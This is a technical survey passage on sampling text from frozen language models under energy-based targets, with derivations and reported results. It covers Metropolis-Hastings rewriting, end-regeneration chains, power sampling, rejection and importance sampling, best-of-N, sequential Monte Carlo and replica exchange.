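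In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompted models behave this way. They gave models a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and asked for another such word. If the proposals are reversible, going round a loop of three words should be equally probable in both directions, because μ cancels. For GPT-5 Nano, the 140 loops they could measure matched this prediction within sampling error. The test covers only single words, and only loops where they observed transitions between every pair, so it is limited evidence about rewriting sentences.

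In the same experiment, some models hardly explored. In 20,000 attempts each, GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5. Gemini ended up alternating between "ATTITUDE" and "DISCIPLINE".

Repeated paraphrasing has a similar problem. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) asked several models to paraphrase human-written texts 15 times in a row and found that the paraphrases settled into a small set of recurring versions. Alternating between prompts or models disrupted these cycles only slightly. An acceptance step can't fix this on its own, because it only chooses among the texts the model proposes. A prompted sampler can therefore make large changes at each step and still explore only a small part of its target distribution.

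### Later methods that leave it out

Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, use a frozen model to rewrite mathematics problems into ones that a second model, the solver, finds harder. Their target is π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β), where π₀ is the frozen model's distribution of problems, r measures difficulty and β controls how strongly difficulty counts. They accept a rewrite on its estimated difficulty alone and write out the factor they omit:

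π₀(x′) · q(x | x′) / (π₀(x) · q(x′ | x))

This factor equals one for every pair only if the rewriting is reversible with respect to π₀. Deng and colleagues say that running their chains longer would not make them exact. The chains were still useful, since a solver trained on the rewritten problems reasoned more accurately than one trained on the frozen model's original problems.

In *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026), the texts are hypotheses about data, such as a rule for labelling a list of numbers. A prompted model revises each hypothesis in response to its mistakes, and the acceptance rule compares only how well the old and new versions explain a batch of data. The rule omits both the prior probability of each hypothesis and the reverse probability, because the method treats the model's probabilities as unavailable. Zhang, Lian and Li acknowledge that this breaks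 detailed balance. The acceptance step can still keep a bad revision from replacing a good hypothesis, and it raised accuracy by 22.2 percentage points on a task where the hidden rule was whether the sum of the digits was even.

Another approach is to assume that the forward and reverse probabilities are equal. *Length Controlled Generation for Black-box LLMs* (2024) does this when revising replies to a requested length, and words its prompts to make the assumption roughly true. But the two probabilities are unlikely to be exactly equal. For example, a model may be likely to delete "very" from a sentence but less likely to restore it when asked to add one word, because it could add many other words instead.

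*Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) repeated this method on newer models and found less benefit from the acceptance step. Keeping earlier attempts in the prompt and accepting every revision often worked as well as or better than using the acceptance step without those attempts. Combining the two generally worked best, reaching exactly the requested length 92.9 per cent of the time with GPT-4.1. A single prompt designed for exact length did 3 to 8 percentage points better across the models and used eight to ten fewer calls on average. Running a chain may be unnecessary when a model can reach the goal by following a prompt.

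*C³TG* (2025) lowers the energy step by step instead of sampling. It scores each rewrite with several attribute classifiers and accepts it only if the energy falls, so it doesn't need proposal probabilities. Over 500 story prompts, the average energy fell from 1.00 to 0.18 in three rounds, with about four attempts per round. But because it never accepts a higher energy, it can get stuck in a local minimum.

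### Later methods that keep it

In *Textual Bayes*, Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues (2025) keep the full acceptance ratio but can only estimate it. They sample prompts for a question-answering model, favouring prompts that fit a written description and lead to correct answers on training questions. They propose each new prompt by using one or more language model calls to criticise and revise the current one. The probability of a revision is a sum over every critique that could have led to it, which is too large to compute, so they estimate it from a single sample of this intermediate text. When a commercial model's probabilities aren't available, they substitute those of an open 70-billion-parameter model. They also estimate the fit to the training data from one question at a time, so the chain only approximates the exact sampler.

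GPT-4o reached 15.0 per cent accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition with ten prompts from the chain. TextGrad, the prompt optimiser that supplied the proposals, reached 11.9 per cent when it accepted every revision and used only the final prompt. On a set of short factual questions, the chain's prompts reached 48.6 per cent and TextGrad reached 46.6 per cent. Part of the gain may come from using ten prompts instead of one, so these results don't isolate the effect of the acceptance step.

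*Finetuning with Sampling* makes the reverse probability easier to compute by having the model rewrite only the ending of a solution. The prompt contains a fixed expert solution to the problem, the opening of the current solution, and an instruction for the model to continue in its own words. The same open model defines the target distribution and, when given this prompt, generates the proposals, so the sampler can compute the probabilities of both the old and new endings directly. The method assumes that the prompted endings stay correct instead of checking each one.

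The aim was to produce training data closer to what the model would write itself. After training on these solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 66.0 per cent of chemistry questions correctly, compared with 61.3 per cent after training on single prompted rewrites without a chain. On medical questions the two methods were almost equal, at 45.8 and 45.7 per cent. With more steps, the chemistry solutions came closer to the model's own distribution and accuracy tended to rise.

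## Regenerating the end of a text

Prompted rewriting is hard to correct because the reverse probability is often unavailable or difficult to compute. A simpler proposal, now common with large autoregressive models, avoids this problem. The sampler cuts the current text at a random point, keeps everything before the cut and has the frozen model write a new ending from left to right. This needs no rewriting prompt, and the new text can be longer or shorter than the old one.

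### The model's probabilities cancel

Let the target be π(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−E(x)), where p is the frozen model. E covers only the other terms here, such as a classifier's, because p(x) already stands for the model's own term. Suppose the current text x has n tokens, counting the one that marks the end. The sampler picks one of the n positions with equal probability, keeps the opening s before it and replaces the old ending b with a new ending b′ from the model. If the new text x′ has n′ tokens, the two proposal probabilities for this cut are

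from x to x′: p(b′ | s) / n

from x′ to x: p(b | s) / n′

Both texts begin with s, so p(x′)/p(x) equals p(b′ | s)/p(b | s). In the Metropolis-Hastings ratio, these probabilities cancel against those in the proposals, which leaves

A(x → x′) = min(1, exp(E(x) − E(x′)) · n/n′)

Dorman and colleagues derive this rule in full. Sometimes more than one cut could turn x into x′, but detailed balance holds for each cut separately, so it also holds for all of them together.

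Suppose the current text has 20 tokens and the proposed one has 40. If their energies are equal, the ratio is 20/40, so the sampler accepts the longer text half the time. If the longer text's energy is lower by 1, the ratio is 2.72 × 0.5 = 1.36, so the sampler always accepts it. At equal energy, the sampler also always accepts a move from the 40-token text to the 20-token one. The length factor is needed because the sampler picks any given position in a 40-token text half as often as in a 20-token one. Without it, the longer text would appear twice as often as it should.

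The cancellation also means the sampler doesn't need token probabilities. It can steer a model through an interface that returns only text, as long as the interface can continue a given opening and samples from the model's unaltered distribution. If the model writes the endings at a different temperature, the probabilities no longer cancel and the sampler has to compute them.

### Translation quality as an energy

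Gonçalo Faria and colleagues used this proposal in *QUEST* to produce sets of good but varied translations. Their reward r comes from CometKiwi-XL, a model trained to predict human ratings of a translation without seeing a reference version. The main target is proportional to exp(r/β), where a smaller β favours high rewards more strongly. This target has no language-model term, so the acceptance ratio keeps the probabilities of the endings:

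exp((r(x′) − r(x))/β) · p(b | s)/p(b′ | s) · n/n′

Faria and colleagues also derive the shorter rule for a target proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)/β), but tested it only in a preliminary comparison.

Faria and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter models to translate between English and both German and Russian, in each direction, and compared chains of 128 steps with 128 independent translations. They measured quality with XCOMET-XL rather than CometKiwi, the reward that guided the chains. The chains offered a better trade-off between quality and variety in six of the eight combinations of model and direction, with gains of up to 2 points for English and Russian. The independent translations were better from German into English. The chains had reached higher CometKiwi scores there too, so Faria and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the reward rather than the sampler. However, the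 chains also did worse on longer sentences, which may need more steps.

One small test shows why regenerating the ending suits a reward that scores the whole sentence. Faria and colleagues generated 25,000 variants of a single translation with each of three proposals. Changing one token almost always lowered the reward, while regenerating the ending raised it about half the time.

A chain of 128 steps generates about half as many tokens as 128 independent translations, because each step keeps half the sentence on average. Running the chains for 2,000 source texts still took 6 hours, compared with 1 hour for independent sampling, because each step has to wait for the previous one and for the reward model.

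The algorithm as printed stores a translation only when the sampler accepts it, but it should also store the current translation again after each rejection. This omission gives too little weight to translations that the chain seldom leaves, which are often the best ones.

### Chains that never break the grammar

If the constraint is a grammar, ordinary endings will often break it, and the sampler will reject every one that does. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) instead generate each ending with grammar-constrained decoding, so every proposal is valid. Blocking invalid tokens distorts the model's probabilities, and the acceptance step corrects for this.

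It is easy to see what the correction does. At each token, grammar-constrained decoding divides the model's probabilities by the total probability of the permitted tokens. Let M(x) be the product of these totals along the text. The model's own probabilities cancel again, and with uniform cuts the acceptance ratio is

M(x′)/M(x) · n/n′

The sampler therefore favours texts in which the grammar blocked little. In the earlier example of three random binary digits with exactly one 1, local blocking produces 100 twice as often as 010 or 001. M is 1/4 for 100, because the grammar forces both zeros, and 1/2 for 010 and 001, because it forces only the last digit. If the sampler regenerates the whole string at every step, it accepts a move from 010 to 100 half the time and always accepts the reverse. The three strings then appear equally often, as they should.

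Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tried three ways of choosing where to cut the text. The first picks a position uniformly at random, the second favours positions where the model is uncertain about the next token, and the third always restarts and regenerates the whole text. They tested all three with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 36 problems that required logical formulas, program conditions or parse trees. After ten steps, the Kullback-Leibler divergence was lower than with plain grammar-constrained decoding by a factor of 2.1 for uniform cuts, 2.4 for cuts at uncertain positions and 5.1 for restarts. These factors are only a rough guide, because measuring the divergence against the unconstrained model adds a constant that no valid sampler can remove. The researchers also compared the methods by steps rather than tokens, although a restart regenerates about twice as much text as a uniform cut. Still,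 keeping part of the old text brought no clear benefit on these problems.

They also used the samples for fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on many automatically varied inputs. When Llama wrote test files for the database SQLite without constraints, only 2 of 500 were valid. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues gave a fuzzer 100 starting files from each method and ran it for an hour, five times over. They then measured the share of the program's branches that it had reached:

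| Source of the starting files | SQLite | XML parser |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar-constrained decoding | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| ASAp, an earlier adaptive method | 29.9% | 11.1% |
| Ten steps, cuts at uncertain positions | 33.7% | 12.8% |

Among the three kinds of chain, those closer to the target distribution reached slightly fewer branches. Fuzzing benefits from varied files, so this result supports using the chains but provides little evidence about whether closeness to the target caused the gain.

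### Power sampling

Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* targets p(x)^α with α = 4, which favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability. It uses no classifier or reward. The idea came from a debate about whether reinforcement learning mostly makes a model concentrate on answers it could already give. If so, sampling might achieve the same effect without training.

Lowering the temperature to 1/4 raises each next-token probability to the fourth power, whereas the power target raises the probability of the whole text to the fourth power. Suppose a model starts with A 40 per cent of the time and then always writes the same ending. Otherwise it starts with B and chooses between two equally likely endings, so each of those texts has a probability of 30 per cent. Low-temperature sampling picks A only 16 per cent of the time, because 0.4⁴ is much smaller than 0.6⁴. Under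 the power target, A has a probability of 61 per cent, because 0.4⁴ is larger than 2 × 0.3⁴, the combined weight of the two texts that start with B.

Karan and Du generate proposals at low temperature and use the acceptance rule to correct for the difference from the target distribution. The fourth powers cancel in the acceptance ratio, leaving the sums that low-temperature sampling used to rescale its probabilities. Each sum is 1 where the model gives a single next token all the probability, and 1/8 where it splits the probability equally between two tokens. In the example, a sampler that rewrites the whole text accepts a move from A to B one time in eight and always accepts the reverse.

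The sampler adds text in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block, it runs ten Metropolis-Hastings steps on everything written so far. A step can cut the text in any earlier block, and the model then regenerates from the cut to the end of the current block.

Karan and Du compared this with training on competition mathematics using GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on MATH500, a mathematics test, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks.

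| Model and test | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on mathematics with the Qwen models and beat it on programming, which the GRPO training had not covered. Its large lead there with Phi-3.5-mini is less informative, because GRPO left that model worse at programming than before training. Power sampling also kept more variety in its answers. With several attempts at each mathematics problem, it solved more problems at least once than GRPO did.

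Most of the gain over ordinary sampling came from the low temperature. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6 per cent of MATH500 at its normal temperature, so lowering the temperature added 19.4 points and the chain another 5.8. It is also doubtful that the chain gets close to its target. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) concludes that power samplers act as a search guided by the model's probabilities and hardly respond to α, so the power distribution can't explain their gains. Karan and Du's results fit this, since accuracy changed little once α was 2 or more. The method may still be a good way to find answers, but these scores are weak evidence that it samples from p(x)^4.

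### Estimating how often rare texts occur

The proportions matter more when we want to measure how often a model produces an unusual text. Dorman and colleagues studied this with TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They asked how often it writes text that is very hard to read, and how often it writes text that it gives an extremely high or low probability.

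The target distribution is proportional to p(x) · exp(−λφ(x)), where φ is the readability score or the log-probability. A negative λ favours high scores and a positive one favours low scores. All the stories continue the same prompt for exactly 100 tokens, so the length factor cancels and the sampler accepts a new ending with probability min(1, exp(−λ(φ(x′) − φ(x)))). Physicists have long used the same move, called transition path sampling, to study rare changes in molecules.

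The chains make rare texts more common. A text with score φ appears exp(−λφ)/Z(λ) times as often as in the original model, so dividing by this factor recovers its original frequency. Z(λ) is unknown, but chains with neighbouring values of λ visit many of the same scores, so its values can be estimated together. Dorman and colleagues used ten values of λ in each direction and increased the magnitude of λ in stages, so that each stage began near its target.

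For each score, Dorman and colleagues generated over 400 million tokens with the chains and about as many by ordinary sampling. The chains gave estimates for texts several orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling could detect. But doubling the number of steps changed some estimates for the rarest texts by nearly their own size, so the researchers trust those estimates only to the right order of magnitude. They discarded samples for which R̂ was 1.1 or more, the older, looser limit.

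Many of the hardest texts to read repeated the same syllable dozens of times, as in a character named "Trurururu", instead of using sophisticated prose. The model still assigned them quite high probabilities. Dorman and colleagues had to cap the readability score at 15, because the sampler rejected nearly every proposal once it reached a text with an extreme score and a high probability.

Their published algorithm never changes the first generated token. This does no harm here because the prompt ends in "rhinoc", which leaves little doubt about the next token. With a more open prompt, each chain would explore only the texts that share its first token. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues' proof of convergence avoids this problem by requiring the sampler to sometimes regenerate the whole text.

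### Early mistakes and long texts

Cutting and regenerating works poorly when the only mistake in a text is near the beginning. To correct it, the sampler has to discard everything after it, and the new ending may be worse than the old one.

Suppose a text has ten lines of equal length, and each line the model writes has a 50 per cent chance of following a rule, whatever the other lines contain. Each failure adds 3 to the energy. If only the first line fails, the sampler can fix it only by cutting at that line, writing a new one that follows the rule, and then writing nine more with almost no failures. The chance of proposing and accepting such a text in one step is about 1 in 850. For a sampler that could rewrite a single line, the chance of fixing the first line would be 1 in 20.

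The model also writes each new ending without access to the old one. It can't change a word in the middle while keeping the rest of the sentence, or fit its wording to a phrase that must come later. Mistakes near the end are easier to reach, but when the cut falls there, the model often writes the same words again. Faria and colleagues saw many of these repeats and note that, once a translation is good, the sampler accepts only small changes. Dorman and colleagues suggest proposals that fill a gap using the text on both sides, as BERT does for single words.

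Power sampling's block-by-block construction reduces the problem by correcting early parts before the text becomes long. But the cost still grows quickly. For an answer of T tokens, with blocks of B tokens and N steps per block, the chain generates about

N · T² / (4B)

tokens. An average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens therefore needs 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. At the maximum length of 3,072 tokens, the factor is 40. *Finetuning with Sampling* uses the same construction, but pays this cost only once for each training example instead of every time someone asks a question. He and colleagues report that sequential Monte Carlo and replica exchange make better use of additional computation than a standard chain.

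### Choosing better cuts and waiting less

Several 2026 papers try to use fewer steps on unpromising cuts. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) cuts more often where the model was uncertain about the next token. It also generates several endings in parallel and chooses one as the candidate, weighting each by its Metropolis-Hastings ratio.

Choosing cuts this way changes the acceptance rule by replacing the factor n/n′ with the probability of choosing that cut in the new text divided by the probability of choosing it in the old one. If the sampler would choose the position 10 per cent of the time in the old text but 5 per cent in the new one, this factor halves the acceptance ratio. *Sample Where You Struggle* leaves the factor out and reports that restoring it barely changes the acceptance ratios. In one version of the method, however, the answers tended to have higher probability than the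 standard sampler's. Accuracy improved, but this is another sign that a method can find better answers without sampling more faithfully from the target distribution.

*REWIND* (2026) also uses uncertainty to choose the cut, but then looks for a line break or punctuation mark within the preceding ten tokens. If there is one, the new ending starts just after it, so the model doesn't have to continue from the middle of a phrase or formula. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) adds replica exchange with a second chain at a lower power.

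*PreSTO* (2026) addresses the waiting time by prefetching, which means preparing proposals for possible later steps before the current proposal is accepted or rejected. This can shorten the wait if there is spare hardware, but some of the prepared text will go unused.

### Answers about images

*Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) extends power sampling to models that answer questions about images. Making such a model concentrate on probable answers can backfire, because a phrase may be probable from the wording alone even if the image doesn't support it. The method therefore compares each token's probability with and without the image, and lowers the token's weight if the image makes it less likely. It also penalizes uncertainty about the next token and adds a term that discourages repetition and stopping too early.

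They tested the target on five sets of questions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Target | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 52.0% |
| Power only | 53.4% |
| Power and image term | 53.8% |
| Power and uncertainty penalty | 51.3% |
| Power, image term and uncertainty penalty | 54.5% |
| All terms | 54.6% |

The uncertainty penalty lowered accuracy when used without the image term, probably because it also rewards confident mistakes. Accuracy was higher with both terms than with either alone. The frozen model came close to the average scores of 53.0 to 56.1 per cent achieved by models trained from the same starting model with reinforcement learning.

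The full method used 22 to 24 times as many tokens as ordinary generation, counting each token twice because the image term requires a second run of the model. To reduce this, Jiang and colleagues divided the reasoning into steps and let the sampler rewrite only the two most recent ones. They also gave the model a plan based on similar questions. These changes lowered the multiple to between 15 and 18, with an average accuracy of 54.3 per cent. The sampler cannot correct an early mistake once it has moved on, so the plan has to prevent more of them. Without the plan, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points on the three tests where they tried this. A newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, wrote the plans, so the reduction in tokens depends partly on a model other than the frozen one.

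Some of the gains may also depend on how Jiang and colleagues ran the ordinary models. On MMStar, a general test of image understanding, their method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 65.3 to 73.2 per cent. But their main table lists 70.9 for the same model without the method, which would reduce the gain from 7.9 points to 2.3.

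## Drawing many drafts instead of running one chain

A Metropolis-Hastings chain must run its steps one at a time, and nobody can be sure that it has run long enough. Several other methods start with independent drafts from the frozen model, which can be generated in parallel, and use the energy to decide which to keep. As before, the target is π(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−E(x)), where p is the frozen model and E covers the other terms.

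### Accepting or rejecting whole drafts

Rejection sampling extends the idea of discarding texts that break a hard constraint to any energy that is never negative. The model writes a draft x, and the sampler accepts it with probability exp(−E(x)) or else starts again with a new draft. One attempt produces and accepts x with probability p(x) · exp(−E(x)). Summing over all texts gives the chance that an attempt succeeds:

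Z = Σ p(x) · exp(−E(x))

The sampler accepts a draft with overall probability Z, the average of exp(−E) over the model's drafts. An accepted text is therefore x with probability p(x) · exp(−E(x))/Z, which is exactly π(x), and the sampler needs 1/Z drafts on average for each accepted text.

If 1 per cent of drafts meet a hard constraint, rejection sampling needs 100 drafts on average to find one that does, although the first 100 all fail 37 per cent of the time. Adding a second, independent constraint that 1 per cent of drafts meet raises the average to 10,000. In the earlier example with three texts, rejection sampling needs an average of 2.4 drafts when the classifier has a weight of 1, 12 at a weight of 4 and 33 at a weight of 10. If we know that no text scores above 0.95, we can subtract the lowest possible energy from E, which reduces the 33 drafts to 20 without changing the target.

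Every accepted text is an exact and independent sample, so there is little reason to run a chain when Z is reasonably large. But the method can't be used without a known lower bound on E, as with a reward model whose highest possible score is unknown.

### Weighting the drafts

Importance resampling needs no such limit. It draws a fixed number of drafts, weights each by exp(−E(x)), and returns one at random with probability proportional to its weight. If the drafts come from a distribution q other than p, the weight is p(x) · exp(−E(x))/q(x).

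The result is exact only as the number of drafts goes to infinity. With a weight of 10 on the classifier, the target gives text C a probability of 98 per cent, but the model generates C only one time in twenty. Ten drafts will not include C 60 per cent of the time, so importance resampling with ten drafts returns C at most 40 per cent of the time.

The average weight is still useful because it is an unbiased estimate of Z, as *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes. For a hard constraint, Z is the probability that the model's output meets the constraint without steering. A Metropolis-Hastings chain doesn't provide this number, because Z cancels in its acceptance rule.

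Quasi-rejection sampling, which Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, is a compromise between the two methods. The user chooses a positive number β, and the sampler accepts a draft from q with probability

min(1, p(x) · exp(−E(x)) / (β · q(x))).

If the ratio p(x) · exp(−E(x))/q(x) never exceeds β, this is ordinary rejection sampling. Otherwise, texts with a ratio above β appear too rarely, because the sampler can't accept a draft with a probability greater than 1. In the three-text example, sampling with β = 0.6 is exact and accepts 5 per cent of the model's drafts. Lowering β to 0.01 raises the acceptance rate to 12 per cent, but text C then makes up only 42 per cent of the accepted texts instead of 98 per cent.

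Eikema and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from the target is at most the target probability of the texts whose ratio exceeds β. They also estimate the distance itself from the drafts, so a user can see how much accuracy they lose by raising the acceptance rate. These estimates depend on the drafts being varied enough. If q almost never produces some important kind of text, even a million drafts may not reveal the problem.

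The first test required GPT-2 to mention "Wikileaks", which it does in about one of every 10,000 texts. Prompting GPT-2 produced drafts that met the constraint more often, though some prompts worked much better than others. The best drafts came from a model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to approximate the target.

In a second test, all the texts had to be biographies of scientists, and half had to be about women. The original model wrote about a female scientist 0.14 per cent of the time. A fine-tuned model supplied the drafts, of which 69 per cent were about scientists and 27 per cent about women. When the sampler accepted one draft in ten, these shares rose to 99.7 and 44.8 per cent. At one in 1,000, they were 99.8 and 49.5 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore took only about ten drafts per accepted text, although the model that wrote the drafts had to be trained first.

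Eikema and colleagues also compared this approach with chains that make local edits. At similar efficiency, the chains' texts met the constraints less often and were less fluent and less varied.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N independent drafts and returns the one with the best score. It was the sample-and-rerank baseline in the style-transfer tests. Increasing N works somewhat like increasing the weight on a classifier, since both move the results further from the original model. In the three-text example, best-of-13 returns text C 49 per cent of the time, about as often as the target with a weight of 4, and best-of-76 matches the target with a weight of 10. The match is less close with many different texts, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, not the differences between them.

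We can calculate how far best-of-N moves from the model if each possible text is very improbable and no two have the same score. Give each text a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's drafts that score below it. The rank of a single draft is then uniformly distributed, while the highest of N ranks has density N · u^(N−1). The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

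log N + (N − 1) · (average of log u) = log N − (N − 1)/N

The average of log u for the best draft is −1/N. The divergence grows slowly with N, from 3.2 at N = 64 to 5.9 at N = 1,000. Conditioning the model on a constraint that 1 per cent of its drafts meet gives a divergence of log 100, or 4.6.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when N² times the probability of the likeliest text is much less than 1, so that the same text is rarely drawn twice. Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of N drafts scores higher than a fresh draft at most N/(N + 1) of the time. Without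 ties, each of the N + 1 drafts is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-4 wins 80 per cent of the time.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

All these methods finish a draft before they judge it. Sequential Monte Carlo judges the drafts while the model is still writing them, and moves its computation to the promising ones. It keeps a set of partial texts, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each partial text by one or more tokens.
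2. Multiply its weight by a factor that reflects how promising the extension is.
3. If the weights have become too uneven, resample by drawing a new set of partial texts from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Then make all the weights equal again.

In the earlier example of lines that must end with "love", about 90 of 100 partial texts start with "The" and 10 with "My". Weighting each text by its chance of success, which is 1 per cent for "The" and 20 per cent for "My", gives the two groups total weights of 0.9 and 2. After resampling, about 31 start with "The" and 69 with "My", which are the correct proportions.

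In general we don't know the chance of success, so the method uses an estimate ψ(s) for each partial text s. If q supplies the next token v, the weight is multiplied by

p(v | s)/q(v | s) · ψ(sv)/ψ(s).

For the finished text, exp(−E(x)) replaces ψ. Without resampling, the intermediate estimates cancel and the total weight is p(x) · exp(−E(x))/q(x), as in importance resampling. With resampling, the estimates affect which partial texts are kept, but the final weights still correct for their errors, so the result approaches the target as the number of particles grows, even if ψ is inaccurate. Using a classifier only to guide the next token does not correct for the classifier's errors.

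Most methods decide when to resample using the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, with the weights scaled to add up to 1. Four particles with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of about 1.9. A common rule is to resample when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles.

### What the twisted version learns

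*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to supply ψ, which it calls a twist function. The ideal twist is the lookahead factor that FUDGE estimates with a classifier. Training instead raises ψ on the openings of texts from the target and lowers it on openings that the current twist overweights. When exact target samples are unavailable, the method trains on weighted drafts.

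One test of the method used a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories and required stories that a classifier rated as toxic with more than 99 per cent probability. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of drafts. Importance resampling from the model's own drafts usually found no qualifying story, while sequential Monte Carlo with learned twists eventually produced nearly exact samples. Using the twists to choose the next token as well reduced the number of particles needed by orders of magnitude. Resampling then made no difference, so the improvement in this case came entirely from the twists' learned lookahead.

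Zhao and colleagues could measure this because the weights give both a lower and an upper estimate of log Z. The upper one requires an exact sample from the target. If the two estimates nearly agree, the samples must be close to the target, a guarantee that R̂ can't give for a chain.

The twists can also guide a frozen model token by token, without resampling, and this can come close to retraining the model on some targets but not others. With a milder target for toxic stories, the guided model had a Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target of 1.11, compared with 3.24 for a guide trained as in FUDGE. Two methods that retrain the model reached 0.98 and 1.09. The twists did worse at writing text that fits a given continuation, with a divergence of 23.9 compared with 13.3 for the better retraining method.

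### Why resampling leaves near-copies

Resampling copies the partial texts with high weights and permanently discards others. After several rounds, most of the remaining texts may share long openings from one or two early drafts. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this path collapse in *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling*. The effective sample size doesn't reveal it, because that measure is highest when the weights are equal, even if every text is a copy of the same one.

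*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) applies sequential Monte Carlo to the power target p(x)^α. It starts with 64 particles, but on average only about 14 distinct partial texts remain after resampling. Even so, turning resampling off lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent.

Their sampler has no learned lookahead. It draws each token at temperature 1/α, and they prove that among proposals that don't look ahead, this choice keeps the weights most stable. The weight is then multiplied by the sum of the token probabilities, each raised to α, so it falls most where the model is uncertain. The sampler can therefore drop a text early because the model was uncertain at the start, even if the text would have ended well. To reduce this risk, Azizi and colleagues increase α from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. Starting at 4 instead lowered accuracy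 to 74.0 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also raise the power gradually, and they resample before drawing the next token instead of after it. Two copies of a partial text can then receive different next tokens, which avoids needless duplication but doesn't bring back discarded openings.

### Replica exchange

In the usual form of replica exchange, the chains that trade texts have different temperatures or powers. A chain with a low power moves easily between different texts, while one with a high power concentrates on the most probable ones. If two chains with powers α and α′ hold texts x and x′, they swap with probability

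min(1, exp((α′ − α) · (log p(x) − log p(x′)))).

Suppose the powers are 1 and 2. If the text in the low-power chain has the higher probability, the chains always swap. If its log-probability is lower by 2, they swap 14 per cent of the time. Swapping lets good texts reach the high-power chain without that chain having to cross the barriers. The swap rule preserves every chain's target distribution, and it needs no new model runs because the sampler has already stored both probabilities.

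He et al. use a different series of distributions, in which each chain holds texts of a different length. The texts have up to 16 blocks of 192 tokens, with one chain for the first block, another for the first two, and so on. To swap texts between neighboring chains, the sampler removes the last block of the longer text and adds a newly written block to the shorter one, so that each text has the right length for its new chain.

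The sampler accepts this exchange with probability min(1, G_new/G_old), where G_new and G_old are the weights that sequential Monte Carlo would give the new and old blocks. For a power target, each weight is the product of p(v | s)^α/q(v | s) over the block's tokens. A good opening can move step by step into longer texts, and neighbouring pairs can exchange in parallel.

*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* keeps the usual ladder of powers. As the text grows, all its chains share the same maximum length, and each also regenerates endings between swaps. The paper identifies a fault in an earlier implementation of power sampling, which regenerated text only up to the current length, so a chain could accept a shorter answer but never lengthen it again.

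In a small example, a model writes either a letter or an end marker with equal probability, up to a limit of two tokens, and the target distribution is proportional to the square of each text's probability. The faulty sampler settles at a total variation distance of 0.5 from the target, however long it runs. Allowing every new ending to reach the maximum length removes this error.

### Comparisons on reasoning problems

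He et al. compared these methods on MATH500 with α = 4. Sequential Monte Carlo used 15 particles, and replica exchange used 30 rounds to match that budget.

| Model | Low temperature | Replica exchange | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.685 | 0.746 | 0.770 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.702 |

Both methods beat Karan and Du's Metropolis-Hastings chain. According to He and colleagues, this is because the chain seldom accepts the long replacements that a large revision needs. But best-of-N, with the model's own probability as the score, beat both the chain and replica exchange, and matched sequential Monte Carlo.

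With the mathematics model, adding a term that favours blocks in which the model is confident raised the best accuracy to 0.777 for sequential Monte Carlo and 0.774 for replica exchange, nearly closing the gap between them. On GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level science questions, all settings with a 32-billion-parameter model scored between 0.458 and 0.512, and neither method was consistently better.

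The two methods differed more when He and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of several answers was correct. Sequential Monte Carlo had the better first answer, but further answers from the same run added little because most were near-copies. Replica exchange gained more from each extra answer and ended up solving more problems.

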